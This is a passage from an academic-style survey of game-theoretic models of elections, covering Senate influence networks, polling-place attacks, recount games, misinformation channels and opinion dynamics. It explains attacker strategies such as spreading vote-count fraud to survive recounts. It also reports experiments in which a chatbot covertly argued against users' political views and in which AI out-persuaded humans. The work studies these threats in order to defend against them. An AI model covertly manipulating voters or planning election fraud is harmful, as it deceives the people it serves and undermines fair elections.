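| 114th Senate, basic | 287,400 | 9 |
| 114th Senate, with ideal points | 3,242 if polarity is near zero | 4 |
| 114th–115th Senates, security bills | 865,578 | 8 |
| 114th–115th Senates, energy bills | 8,711,782 | 11 |

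The third and fourth rows describe the same senators in the same Congress, yet one set is more than twice as large as the other. The rise from six members to ten between the 110th and 112th Congresses is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of polarisation.

### Fit, forecasts and party lines

Phillips and colleagues report errors of 5 to 7 percent on bills outside the training data, and Irfan and Gordon report 16 percent. These are *best-response errors*, which measure how often a senator's actual vote differs from the model's best response to the other senators' actual votes. The results show that senators' votes are closely related, but a forecaster has to predict all 100 votes before anyone has cast one. Even with an error of 6 percent per senator, it is very unlikely that every vote is a best response at once. If the errors were independent, that would happen on about one bill in 500.

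The two studies also split their data differently. Phillips and colleagues randomly divided the bills in each group into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, so the training data could include votes held after the ones they were predicting. They also filled in missing votes with the average vote of the senator's party, which makes party members look more alike than they were. Irfan and Gordon split their data by session, which is closer to forecasting and probably a harder test. But they used the second session to choose their settings, so even the 16 percent may be a little optimistic.

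In the main example, the Senate's Keystone vote, predicting by party alone does about as well as the model. The bill passed by 62 votes to 36, with nine Democrats joining the Republicans, so predicting that every Republican would vote yes and every Democrat no would have been right about 89 of the 98 senators who voted. The model's equilibrium was right about 91 of 100. The basic game was right about 50, which shows that knowing what a bill is about improves predictions. It does not show that the network adds anything to knowing the senators' parties.

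The richer game makes far narrower predictions than the basic game, but the actual vote is among them less often. Irfan and Gordon score each game by dividing the share of votes that are equilibria by the number of equilibria, and report that their game is more than 20 times as precise as the basic one. If the scores use the equilibrium counts of 3,242 and 287,400, they imply that only about a third as many of the votes are exact equilibria in the richer game.

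The learning method also treats all equilibria as equally likely, although some are clearly much more common than others. The Supreme Court, for example, was unanimous in 45 percent of its cases. The finding that 5 percent of Senate equilibria would end a filibuster therefore does not mean that 5 percent of attempts would succeed.

### Correlation read as influence

A regression of one senator's votes on another's cannot show whether the second influences the first. Two senators from oil-producing states may vote alike on energy because their voters want the same things. The regression would link them even if they had never spoken, and in that case a lobby that won over one would gain nothing with the other.

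Ideal points help show how much of the learned network reflects shared ideology. When Phillips and colleagues added them to their four games, the party clusters became less distinct and many more negative links appeared between the parties. Modularity, a measure of how strongly links stay within the parties, fell from 0.79–0.89 to 0.54–0.69. The senators and their votes were the same, so the weights depend heavily on what else the researcher puts in the model. Phillips and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the ideal points from the network because the method learns both at once.

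Honorio and Ortiz acknowledge that games learned from real votes are "impossible to validate" and rely on anecdotal evidence instead. In their game for the 110th Congress, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden and John McCain directly influence very few colleagues. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that all four were busy running for president and that their influence passed through other senior members. This may be true, but candidates also miss many votes, which could weaken their measured links even if they had not lost influence.

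A deeper problem with inferring payoffs from behaviour is that many false explanations can fit the data perfectly. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points this out, and the false explanations include games like the one with all weights at zero. Several less extreme sets of weights may also produce the same equilibria. For example, doubling all of a senator's weights and the threshold changes no vote. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating the whole set of payoffs consistent with what the players did, and proves how much data this takes for two players. In a legislature, this approach would show which influential sets of senators remain influential under every set of weights that fits the votes, and which depend on an arbitrary choice among those weights, but nobody has yet extended it to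 100 senators.

More data solves only part of the problem. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) establishes how many noisy votes are sufficient, and how many are necessary, to recover all the equilibria of a game in which each player is influenced by only a few others. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) gives similar results for the method of running one regression per player. Both assume that the votes come from a linear influence game. If shared constituencies produced the votes instead, a longer record would only give more precise estimates of the wrong weights.

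*Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity* (2017) extends the approach to more general games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour. When each player has two actions, these are equivalent to linear influence games. The paper's data include the votes of 193 countries on 847 United Nations resolutions. In the equilibria of the resulting game, nearly all the members of each connected group vote yes.

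*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) studies games that change with an outside signal, much as the Senate game changes with the bill. It requires only that the observed choices be approximately in equilibrium, which suits legislators, who may not always choose the best response. Its guarantees hold for *convex* games, in which players can adjust their choices smoothly, so they do not apply directly to yes-or-no votes.

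The most direct test would be to look at cases where something outside the network changes one senator's vote. The colleagues linked to that senator should then change their votes as the game predicts if the weights measure influence, but not if they only measure similarity. Irfan and Ortiz propose applying the model, with assumed weights for the new senator, to the election of the Republican Scott Brown to Ted Kennedy's former seat in Massachusetts. The votes that followed could also be used to test the model.

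## Attacking and protecting the vote count

An attacker who cannot change enough voters' minds may still be able to change which votes count, either by closing polling places with threats or bombs or by altering the totals that officials report. Closing a polling place leaves no ballots to recount, so the defender has to protect it in advance, and the attacker moves second in games about polling places. When someone alters a total, the ballots usually still exist, so in games about recounts the attacker moves first and the defender looks at the results before deciding where to recount.

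### Removing polling places

In *Optimally Protecting Elections* (2016), Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues model attacks that close polling places, such as the bombings that killed more than 30 people on the day of Pakistan's 2013 election. Every voter belongs to one polling place and votes for one candidate. The defender protects some places, the attacker closes up to a fixed number of the others, and the candidate with the most remaining votes wins. Both sides know how many votes each candidate has at each place.

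Suppose the attacker can remove one of these four places:

| Polling place | Honest winner W | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 140 | 120 | 115 |

To find out whether W can lose, the attacker checks each rival in turn by removing the place where W leads that rival by the most. Against X that is place 1, and removing it puts X ahead 100 votes to 90. Against Y it is place 2, and removing it puts Y ahead 105 to 100. An attacker who can remove five places checks each rival by removing the five where W's lead is largest. This takes little more work than sorting a list once for each rival, so the attack is easy to compute even in a large election.

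The method works because the attacker does not care who replaces W. If the attacker wants X to win, X has to beat everyone at once, and removing a place where W is strong may help Y. The longer version of the study, *Optimal defense against election control by deleting voter groups* (2018), covers both kinds of attacker and mentions an earlier proof that making a chosen candidate win is NP-complete.

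### Why protecting the places is harder

In the example, a defender who can protect only one place cannot guarantee that W wins. If the defender protects place 1, the attacker removes place 2, and vice versa. Protecting both places guarantees that W wins.

In general, the defender has to block every rival at once. Suppose W leads each rival by one vote at a few places and ties with that rival everywhere else, and the attacker can remove every unprotected place. Then, for each rival, the defender must protect at least one of the places where W leads that rival. This is the hitting set problem, which also came up in the search for influential senators. Yin and colleagues use it to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of guards is enough.

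Dey, Misra and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* that the problem is NP-complete even with three candidates. With two it is easy, because the defender just protects the places where the winner leads by the most.

They also give a method that works well when both sides can act at only a few places. It first finds one successful attack. The defender must protect at least one of the places that this attack removes, so the method tries protecting each of them in turn and looks for another attack that still succeeds. If the attacker can remove three places and the defender can protect four, repeating this step leads to at most 3⁴ = 81 sets of protected places, however many polling places the country has.

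Dey and colleagues tested a simpler rule on simulated elections with 12,000 voters in 12 groups. For each rival, the rule lists the groups where the winner leads that rival by the most, and it protects the groups that appear on the most lists. The rule was optimal in more than 70 percent of cases, but that figure includes elections that no defence could have saved, so it is a weaker measure of how often the honest winner still won.

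### Random protection

A defender with too few guards can still choose at random which places to protect. In the example, protecting place 1 or place 2 with equal probability lets W survive an attack half the time. Choosing among all four places at random would save W only a quarter of the time, since the attacker would remove place 1 or 2. If the defender knows that the attacker wants X to win, it should always protect place 1, because no other removal makes X the winner.

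Coverage numbers, which simplified the airport games, do not work here when the attacker removes several places, because whether W survives depends on which places the defender protects together. Yin and colleagues instead use a method called a *double oracle*, which starts with a few strategies for each side and solves that small game by linear programming. It then searches all of each side's possible strategies for a better reply, adds any it finds, and solves the game again. When neither side has a better reply, the result is an equilibrium of the full game.

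This method gives an exact answer when the attacker only wants W to lose, because that game is zero-sum. When the attacker wants a particular candidate to win, the game is general-sum and can be approximated with two zero-sum games. In one, the attacker tries only to defeat W, and in the other, the defender tries only to stop the attacker's candidate. The better of the two resulting defences matched the exact solution in all but one of 1,500 simulated elections.

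They compared the equilibrium defence with protecting places at random and with always protecting the places where the winner's lead over the next candidate is largest. The second rule cannot choose between places 1, 2 and 3 above, because the lead is 5 votes in each. The equilibrium defence was clearly better on simulated elections, on 2,597 votes from the 2002 French presidential election and on the 12 largest districts of Michigan in 2016. But the French data had only six districts, and a state has thousands of polling places. As in the airport simulations, the attacker here always behaved as the model assumes.

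Random protection also makes the attacker's problem harder. The attacker must find a set of places whose removal works against many possible arrangements of guards, which is NP-complete even with two candidates. Yin and colleagues count this as a reduction in the election's vulnerability. The reduction may not be large, because their method computes the defence by repeatedly solving the attacker's problem, and an attacker could run the same software.

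Their first model assumes that the defender knows how each place will vote. In a later version, the defender knows only the probability of each possible result, while the attacker still knows the exact result. A defender who planned for six or fewer results drawn from that distribution protected the election almost as well as one who planned for all 60 possible results.

### One recount or two

In *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots*, Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019) study an attacker who changes the vote counts in a limited number of districts. The defender sees the altered results and recounts some of those districts, which restores their true counts.

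Suppose the honest winner leads the runner-up by 30 votes, and the attacker swings one district by 50 and another by 35. (A swing is a change in the lead, so moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up counts as two and adding a false vote for the runner-up counts as one.) The reported results put the runner-up ahead by 55. Recounting the first district removes the larger swing, but the remaining 35 exceeds the honest lead of 30, so the runner-up still wins by 5. Recounting both districts restores the honest result.

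With two candidates, a false result survives one recount if the swings add up to more than the honest lead even after leaving out the largest. If the swings from largest to smallest are *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ and the honest lead is *M*, the condition is

*s*₂ + *s*₃ + … + *s*ₙ > *M*.

To survive *r* recounts, the sum must still exceed *M* after leaving out the *r* largest swings.

The attacker therefore has a reason to spread the fraud evenly. If the lead is 30 and there is one recount, an attacker who targets two districts needs a swing of 31 in each, or 62 in total. Targeting three districts reduces the total to 47 (16, 16 and 15), and targeting ten reduces it to 35. But Elkind and colleagues point out that with each extra district, the attacker may have to bribe or intimidate more officials and face a greater risk that people reject the result.

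Moving second helps the defender. If it had to protect one district in advance and the attacker could see which one, the attacker could change the result with a single swing of 31 in any other district.

Shah, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Blotto on the Ballot*, find a similar pattern when a party adds false votes and officials send inspectors to some polling stations. An inspector cancels all the false votes at one station, and each extra false vote at a station costs the party more than the last. Against *K* inspectors, the party's optimal plan is to have at least *K* + 1 stations tie for the most false votes, whether or not the inspectors can see where the false votes are. If they cannot, they have to randomise and should more often visit stations where false votes cost the party less. For example, if costs rise with the square of the number of false votes and one of two stations is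 twice as expensive, a single inspector should visit the cheaper one two-thirds of the time.

In their model, nobody knows the honest totals exactly, so cheating raises a party's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. In a simulated US national vote, cheating raised one party's chance of winning from 42 percent to 61 percent against two inspectors and to 55 percent against ten. The model uses assumed costs of cheating and has one inspector cancel all the fraud in a state, so these figures only illustrate the method.

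### When a recount can elect the wrong person

With two candidates, the defender should recount the districts with the largest swings, but with three this can fail. Suppose the true count is 101 votes for A and 100 each for B and C. The attacker moves 14, 18 and 22 votes from B to C in three districts and 40 from C to B in a fourth, so C wins with 114. If the defender recounts the district where 14 votes were moved, the other changes cancel out and A wins. Recounting the district with 18 or 22 moved votes makes B the winner, and recounting the one with 40 leaves C the winner with 154.

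Finding changes that cancel out is easy with four districts but NP-complete in general. Elkind and colleagues show that the defender's problem is hard both when the candidate with the most votes overall wins and when districts have different weights, as in US presidential elections. A fast method exists if every district has the same weight. Another method is workable when there are few candidates, but with three candidates its running time can grow with the cube of the number of voters, so it is better suited to small electorates.

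The attacker's problem is often harder still. When the candidate with the most votes overall wins, it is NP-hard even if the defender cannot recount anything, because the attacker may have to take votes from two rivals in exactly the right proportions. When districts have different weights, the attacker must also check that no recount can undo the attack, which is itself a hard problem.

These results offer less protection than they seem to, because the hardest cases under district weights involve giving districts to candidates the attacker does not support. An attacker that gives districts only to its own candidate can quickly find a winning attack whenever one exists. Elkind and colleagues note that attackers may have to use such simple plans, because local officials might struggle to follow complicated instructions.

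An attacker can sometimes win by taking votes away from its own candidate when only adding votes would fail, though. In one of their examples, the true count is 9 votes for A, 6 for the attacker's candidate P and 4 for B. The attacker can alter two districts, and the defender can recount one, which restores its true votes. If the attacker only gives votes to P, one recount is enough to keep A ahead. Instead, the attacker moves P's 6 votes, which are all in one district, to B, and moves 3 of A's votes in another district to P. The count is now 10 for B, 6 for A and 3 for P. If the defender recounts the second district, B beats A by 10 to 9. If it recounts the first, P wins with 9 votes to A's 6 and B's 4. Neither recount makes A the winner, so the defender recounts the first district, because it prefers P, who has more true votes than B.

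### Small budgets

Real budgets are small, but Gowda, Misra and Patel (2020) show that limiting each side to a few districts removes only some of the hard cases. If an attacker has altered 1,000 districts and the defender can recount five, the defender has about eight trillion sets of five to choose from. The paper gives strong evidence that when there are many candidates, every method needs a search that grows steeply with the number of districts. The same holds for an attacker choosing which few districts to alter, even if the defender cannot recount any.

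Attacks are hard to plan, but the damage is also hard to undo optimally. The recount problem is easy when there are few districts, because the defender can try every combination of districts to recount. It is also easy when fraud affects only a few of many districts and the defender knows which ones. Ten altered districts give at most 1,024 combinations.

### Real recounts and audits

In the recount game, the defender knows the true result in every district before recounting any. Elkind and colleagues admit that this is not entirely realistic but argue that independent polls can give fairly accurate figures for each district. Polls could expose a large fraud, but not one like the example above, where the larger swing was 50 votes. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or 300 votes in a district of 10,000.

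A defender who doesn't know where the fraud is may recount the wrong places. If two of ten districts report false counts and the defender recounts two at random, the chance of finding both is 1 in 45. The chance of finding at least one is 38 percent, which may be enough if one false count triggers a full recount. Risk-limiting audits also use random samples. Officials check a sample of paper ballots and keep adding to it until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. They don't need to know the true result or where the fraud is.

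*A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) is closer to this practice. It defines a defence as a plan of tests and countermeasures for judging whether the announced outcome is correct. It also specifies what an attacker may be unable to do undetected, such as altering marks on paper ballots or corrupting a group of auditors from several parties. The recount game depends on such safeguards because it assumes that every recount restores the true count. Elkind and colleagues acknowledge that a recount is of little use if someone has burned down the polling station.

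Each side in the game also knows how many districts the other can change or recount. Recount fees may give an attacker some idea of the defender's budget. In Wisconsin in 2016, for example, starting a recount cost $3.5 million. An attacker who is unsure can change extra districts as a margin of safety. If the true winner leads by 30, changing a third district with a swing of 31 lets the false result survive two recounts instead of one. The defender has no comparable way to learn the attacker's budget.

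The defender in the model wants the winner to have as many honest votes as possible, but the people who pay for recounts often want their own candidate to win. In Washington State in 2004, the Democratic Party paid $730,000 for a statewide hand recount, and its candidate, Christine Gregoire, became governor. A party has no reason to pay for a recount that would help someone else, so fraud against a candidate without money may go unchallenged. In a statewide recount, the defender also doesn't have to choose which districts to recount, the choice that makes the problem hard.

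Some recounts correct mistakes instead of fraud. Elkind and colleagues cite the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota, which Al Franken won after a recount revealed that officials had wrongly rejected 953 absentee ballots. The game assumes that every district has a single true count that a recount will reveal, but the Minnesota dispute was partly about which ballots were valid.

Elkind and colleagues suggest a game in which the defender divides its budget between protection before the vote and recounts afterwards. Money spent on keeping polling places open and ballots safe would also make later recounts more useful.

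## Misinformation sent to voters through media channels

An attacker can try to influence voters instead of tampering with polling places or vote totals. Wilder and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation*, model this as a game over advertising channels, such as television programmes, social media groups or search terms. The two-channel game in the first section, with audiences of 600 and 300, is its smallest case, in which each side picks one channel and every message and correction works.

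### Counting the voters who switch

The election has two candidates, and the attacker supports one of them. The attacker sends a false story through a limited number of channels. Only voters who start out preferring the other candidate can switch, so even a large channel is of little use if its audience already agrees with the attacker. The defender, perhaps a platform or a news organisation, can label the story or send a correction on a limited number of channels.

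Each link between a channel *u* and a voter *v* has two probabilities. The *switching probability* *p*ᵤᵥ is the chance that the story makes the voter switch if the attacker uses that channel. The *immunisation probability* *q*ᵤᵥ is the chance that the defender's action there makes the voter immune to the story. If the defender chooses the set of channels *D* and the attacker chooses *A*, the expected number of voters who switch is

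*f*(*D*, *A*) = Σᵥ *θ*ᵥ × Π₍ᵤ in D₎ (1 − *q*ᵤᵥ) × [1 − Π₍ᵤ in A₎ (1 − *p*ᵤᵥ)].

*θ*ᵥ is 1 if the voter starts out preferring the other candidate and 0 if not. The first product is the chance that none of the defender's corrections works on this voter, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of the attacker's messages works. If a voter uses two attacked channels, each with a switching probability of 0.1, and one defended channel with an immunisation probability of 0.5, the voter switches with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.095.

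The attacker wants to maximize *f* and the defender wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum and the order of moves does not matter. The defender's best plan changes when corrections sometimes fail. If corrections in the two-channel game work 80 percent of the time, the defender should protect the larger channel three days in four and loses 240 voters on average, compared with 200 when corrections always work. If they work half the time or less, the defender should protect the larger channel every day, because attacking it still gains the attacker at least as many voters as attacking the unprotected smaller channel.

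The defender in this game is neutral about who wins and only tries to limit the number of changed votes. This can be a poor way to protect the election result. Suppose that, in the two-channel game, the candidate who would win without an attack leads by 500 votes. A successful attack on either channel reverses the result, since even 300 switched votes change the margin by 600. To protect the result, the defender should protect each channel with equal probability, which works half the time. Protecting the larger channel two thirds of the time, the optimal strategy in the original game, works only one time in three because the attacker will use the smaller one.

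### When each voter has one channel

If each voter uses only one channel, as when every channel serves a different demographic group, each channel contributes separately to the vote total. Attacking a channel wins a fixed number of votes, and defending it saves a fixed number, whatever else either side does. The payoffs are then *linear*, and each side's best response is to rank the channels and choose the top few.

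Wilder and Vorobeychik find an equilibrium by having a computer play both sides many times, using a method called *follow the perturbed leader*:

1. For each channel, each side adds up how much it would have gained by choosing that channel in every round so far, given what the opponent did.
2. It adds a random number to each total.
3. It chooses the channels with the highest totals, as many as its budget allows.
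4. After many rounds, each side's mixed strategy is to pick one of its own past choices at random.

In the two-channel game, the defender's total for the larger channel grows by 600 each time the attacker uses that channel, and the total for the smaller channel grows by 300 each time the attacker uses the smaller one. The two totals grow at the same rate if the attacker uses the larger channel one time in three, which is the equilibrium. If the attacker uses it more often, the defender moves to that channel and the attacks start to fail. Without the random numbers, an opponent who knew the rule could predict every choice.

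The method guarantees that, over many rounds, neither side could have done much better by sticking to any single choice, so in a zero-sum game the two records of past play are close to an equilibrium. For an error of at most 1 percent of the electorate, the proof requires 40,000 rounds for each channel in the larger of the two budgets, or 400,000 rounds if that budget is ten channels. Each round takes little more computation than sorting a list, and the number of rounds does not grow with the number of voters.

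### When audiences overlap

Most people use several channels. Suppose 200 of the voters in the two-channel game use both, so the channels reach 700 different people instead of 900. A defender who has already protected the larger channel gains only 100 more people by protecting the smaller one. This pattern of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*. Because of it, a channel's value to either side depends on which others that side has chosen.

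Overlap also helps the defender, because in the formula a correction on one channel protects a voter against the story on every channel. An attack on the smaller channel now wins only 100 voters if the defender protects the larger one, and an attack on the larger wins only 400 if the defender protects the smaller. The defender should protect the larger channel 80 percent of the time, and loses 80 voters on average. The assumption that protection carries over between channels suits a correction that people remember, but not a warning label, which does nothing for someone who sees the same story elsewhere without one. If protection worked only on the channel where the defender applied it, the expected loss would be 200 again.

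The defender's best strategy is hard even to approximate. If the attacker has the budget for every channel and all messages and corrections work, the defender only has to choose the channels that together reach the most voters, which is the maximum coverage problem. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 63 percent of the best possible reach.

Wilder and Vorobeychik's method for this case keeps one probability for each channel the attacker might use. In every round, the defender builds a reply greedily, one channel at a time, adding whichever saves the most additional voters. The attacker then raises the probabilities of the channels that would have won more votes against that reply and rescales all the probabilities to fit its budget. The defender's mixed strategy is again a random pick from its past replies.

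The guarantee is weaker than in the one-channel case. The defender's loss may be up to twice the minimum, plus a small error, because the simulated attacker is only guaranteed to learn attacks about half as damaging as the best ones. The defender also needs a larger budget. Suppose an attack would win 1,000 voters with no defence, and the best ten channels would save all but 10 of them. Choosing ten channels greedily is guaranteed to save only 63 percent as many, which could leave 374 voters lost. Choosing fifty greedily would leave at most 17 lost.

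For an error of 1 percent of the electorate, the budget must be at least 4.6 times as large. The guarantee therefore compares a defender who can protect 46 or more channels with the best result possible for a defender who can protect ten. If a defender can protect only ten channels, the guarantee does not apply.

### Not knowing whom voters prefer

So far, both sides have known every voter's preference. Wilder and Vorobeychik relax this in three ways, and their guarantees survive each time:

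- **Both sides know only the odds.** The term *θ*ᵥ becomes the probability that the voter prefers the other candidate. Nothing else in the formula changes, so the same methods work. It makes no difference whether voters' preferences are correlated.
- **The attacker knows the preferences and the defender knows the odds.** The computer draws many possible electorates and simulates a separate attacker for each. The defender responds to the average of these attackers.
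- **The defender's estimate is wrong for a limited number of voters, in the worst possible way.** The attacker receives an extra private channel to each voter, which always works and which the defender cannot block, and may use as many of these as there are errors. The attacker's problem keeps its form but has two budgets instead of one.

Using private channels to model the last case probably overstates the harm, because a private channel always wins over a voter whom the defender has misjudged. Under the payoff formula, that voter switches only if a message works.

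### Tests on advertising data

Wilder and Vorobeychik tested the method for overlapping audiences on a Yahoo record of advertisers bidding on search phrases, treating phrases as channels and advertisers as voters. They averaged the results over 30 samples, each with 100 channels and 500 voters. They set voters' preferences at random, along with every switching and immunisation probability, which ranged from 0 to 0.2.

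The defender got no extra budget in these tests, yet after 50 rounds its loss was on average within 1.4 to 5.3 percent of the best possible. The tests used budgets of 5, 10 or 20 channels on each side, and the gap was largest when both sides had 20. The doubled loss and larger budget in the guarantee therefore seem to describe a worst case that did not arise here.

Against an attacker with many channels, a moderate defence budget greatly reduced the damage, and further spending added little. Against an attacker with few channels, even a large defence budget helped little, because the defender rarely chose the channels the attacker was using. The attacker's payoff hardly changed when the defender knew only the odds of each voter's preference, even if the attacker knew the preferences themselves. Wilder and Vorobeychik conclude that a defender gains a lot from a rough estimate of who supports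 whom. With worst-case errors, the damage rose in proportion to their number, as one would expect if each error gives the attacker a private channel.

These tests are better evidence about the algorithm than about elections, because the links represent which companies bid on which phrases and the probabilities are invented. An average switching probability of 0.1 means a single channel converts, on average, one in ten of the opposing voters it reaches.

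### Stories that voters pass on

The channels in this game reach voters directly, and voters do not talk to one another. An earlier paper, *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2018), instead models a story spreading from person to person. The attacker picks a few people to receive the story, and each person it influences makes one attempt to influence each contact, with a fixed chance of success. The model has no defender.

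The difficulty of the attacker's problem depends on its goal. If it wants the largest expected change in the margin between two candidates, choosing people greedily achieves at least 63 percent of the best result. If it wants the highest probability of winning, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best result, unless P equals NP. The second goal is harder because an attacker who needs 50 more votes is no more likely to win after gaining the first 49, so a method that adds one person at a time can't tell which people to choose.

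Wilder and Vorobeychik tested attacks with both goals on four networks of between 1,224 and 2,888 nodes, including Facebook users and political blogs. With two candidates, the greedy method achieved at least 98.8 percent of the best change in margin that an exact solver found. With five or ten candidates, it achieved at least 73 percent. When the goal was to maximize the probability of winning, a modified greedy method averaged 40 to 60 percent of the exact solver's result. In some elections that the attacker could only just win, it found a plan with a 0.1 percent chance of success where the exact solver found one with 99 percent. An attacker could also use the exact solver, at least on networks of this size, so the greedy method's weakness gives a defender limited protection.

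### How far messages move voters

The results of these models depend on the switching probability, which combines the chance that a voter receives a message with the chance that the voter then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that most experiments on persuasive AI measure only acceptance, because they pay people to read messages or talk to a chatbot.

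In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their own view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment, treated as a yes-or-no vote, had moved by 1 percentage point. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change the person's mind moved support by 21 points.

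Because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, nearly everyone in the study could have switched, so these figures are close to the game's switching probability. This probability was about 0.01 for the covert channel, a tenth of the average in the Yahoo tests. For the open conversation, it was slightly above the top of the range in those tests, but only for people who had such a conversation.

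Both steps failed in the covert case. Four in ten participants never heard the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did hear it changed their opinions about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, perhaps because the covert remarks were short and came up in conversations about something else. Velez and colleagues also expected opinions on this issue to be easy to change, and they would expect smaller effects in a prominent election. However, they kept the chatbot deliberately restrained, and a less subtle company could probably do more. Participants still rated the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, a drawback for the attacker that the game does not include.

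Advertising also seems to have little effect on votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of its effect on vote choice. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would persist outside the survey, and the median answer was 14 percent. Using the lowest answer, 1 percent, they estimate that online video advertisements cost $100 per vote, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbot conversations. With the median answer, the advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbots. Getting people to talk to a political chatbot is also hard. When Chen and colleagues offered a dollar for a conversation, fewer than 1 percent of those who saw the offer sent two messages.

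The second step, by contrast, can be large. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for British policy proposals in text conversations of about 14 minutes. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, who ranged from online survey workers to champion debaters. Some might have changed their answers anyway, so the figures may overstate the switching probability.

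When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied to them. This suggests that voters will not protect themselves and that a defender is useful. But a correction must pass through the same two steps as the story. Velez and colleagues cite trials in which conversations with an AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but those participants had agreed to the conversation.

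### What a small switching probability changes

Dividing every switching probability in the one-channel game by 100 also divides every payoff by 100 and leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged. With audiences of 600,000 and 300,000 and a switching probability of 0.01, the defender still protects the larger channel two thirds of the time but loses 2,000 votes on average, instead of the 200,000 it would lose if every message worked. Two thousand switches change the margin by 4,000 votes, enough to decide a close election but not most others. The game cannot show whether the defence is worth paying for, because it treats the defender's budget as fixed and already spent.

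The advice fails when the errors differ between channels. Suppose the larger channel is television, with a switching probability of 0.01, and the smaller is a chatbot. A defender who uses the open conversations' estimate of 0.21 for the chatbot will protect the chatbot 91 percent of the time. If the chatbot's true probability is 0.01, the attacker chooses television and wins about 5,500 votes on average instead of 2,000. Mixing estimates from paid conversations with estimates from ordinary use could therefore do more harm than using estimates that are all ten times too high.

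Small switching probabilities also simplify the attacker's problem when audiences overlap. Two messages with a switching probability of 0.01 each convert 1.99 percent of the people who receive both, almost twice as many as one message, so the attacker can again rank its channels individually. The defender's problem stays hard as long as corrections work well, because a second correction to the same person then adds much less than the first.

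The formula is probably wrong about repetition, however. It treats each message as an independent chance to switch a voter, so three messages with a switching probability of 0.1 convert 27 percent of voters. In the covert experiment, the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effects were too small for a precise comparison, but someone who resists an argument once will probably resist it again. If so, an attacker gains less from reaching the same audience through several channels than the game predicts, and more from reaching new people.

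The game also takes place at a single moment and treats every switch as permanent, although opinions keep changing and other persuaders may win voters back. If effects fade as quickly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a story in the spring will do little to change votes in the autumn, so a defender should save most of its budget for the last weeks of a campaign.

When voters pass stories on, the total damage is much more sensitive to the probabilities. If each person has 20 contacts and convinces each with probability 0.1, one believer creates two more on average, and the story can spread through much of the network. At 0.01, one believer creates an average of 0.2 more, so the story dies out after convincing about 1.25 people for each initial believer, including that believer. This model assumes that people pass on a story only if it has influenced them. Real users decide whether to check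 or share a story, and they can spread an entertaining one widely even if it changes few votes.

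## Competing to shift opinions

In the games about media channels, a voter either switches or does not. But many political opinions, such as how high taxes should be or how strictly to control guns, can shift by degrees. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a widely used model of such opinions in 1990. Each person has an *intrinsic opinion*, which is private and fixed, and an *expressed opinion*, which shifts as they listen to their neighbours. Both are numbers on a scale.

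### Compromise as an equilibrium

The model can be read as a game in which each person wants to stay close to their own intrinsic opinion and also close to what their neighbours say. Person *i* chooses an expressed opinion *z*ᵢ to minimise the cost

*c*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)² + (1 − *α*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)²,

where *s*ᵢ is the intrinsic opinion, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link to neighbour *j*, and *α*ᵢ is the person's *stubbornness*, between 0 and 1. The best response is a weighted average of the person's own intrinsic opinion and the neighbours' expressed ones.

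Suppose two linked users have intrinsic opinions 1 and −1, a link of strength 1, and a stubbornness of ½, so each cares equally about staying close to their intrinsic opinion and agreeing with the other. Each user's best response is halfway between their intrinsic opinion and what the other says. If both start by saying what they think, they move to 0, then to ½ and −½, then to ¼ and −¼, and converge to ⅓ and −⅓. Each is then ⅔ away from their intrinsic opinion and ⅔ away from the other user, at a cost of ½(⅔)² + ½(⅔)² = 4/9. The total cost is 8/9.

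Together they could lower the total slightly, to 4/5, by saying ⅕ and −⅕, but neither takes into account that moving closer also helps the other. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) cites an earlier proof that the total at equilibrium is never more than 9/8 of the minimum.

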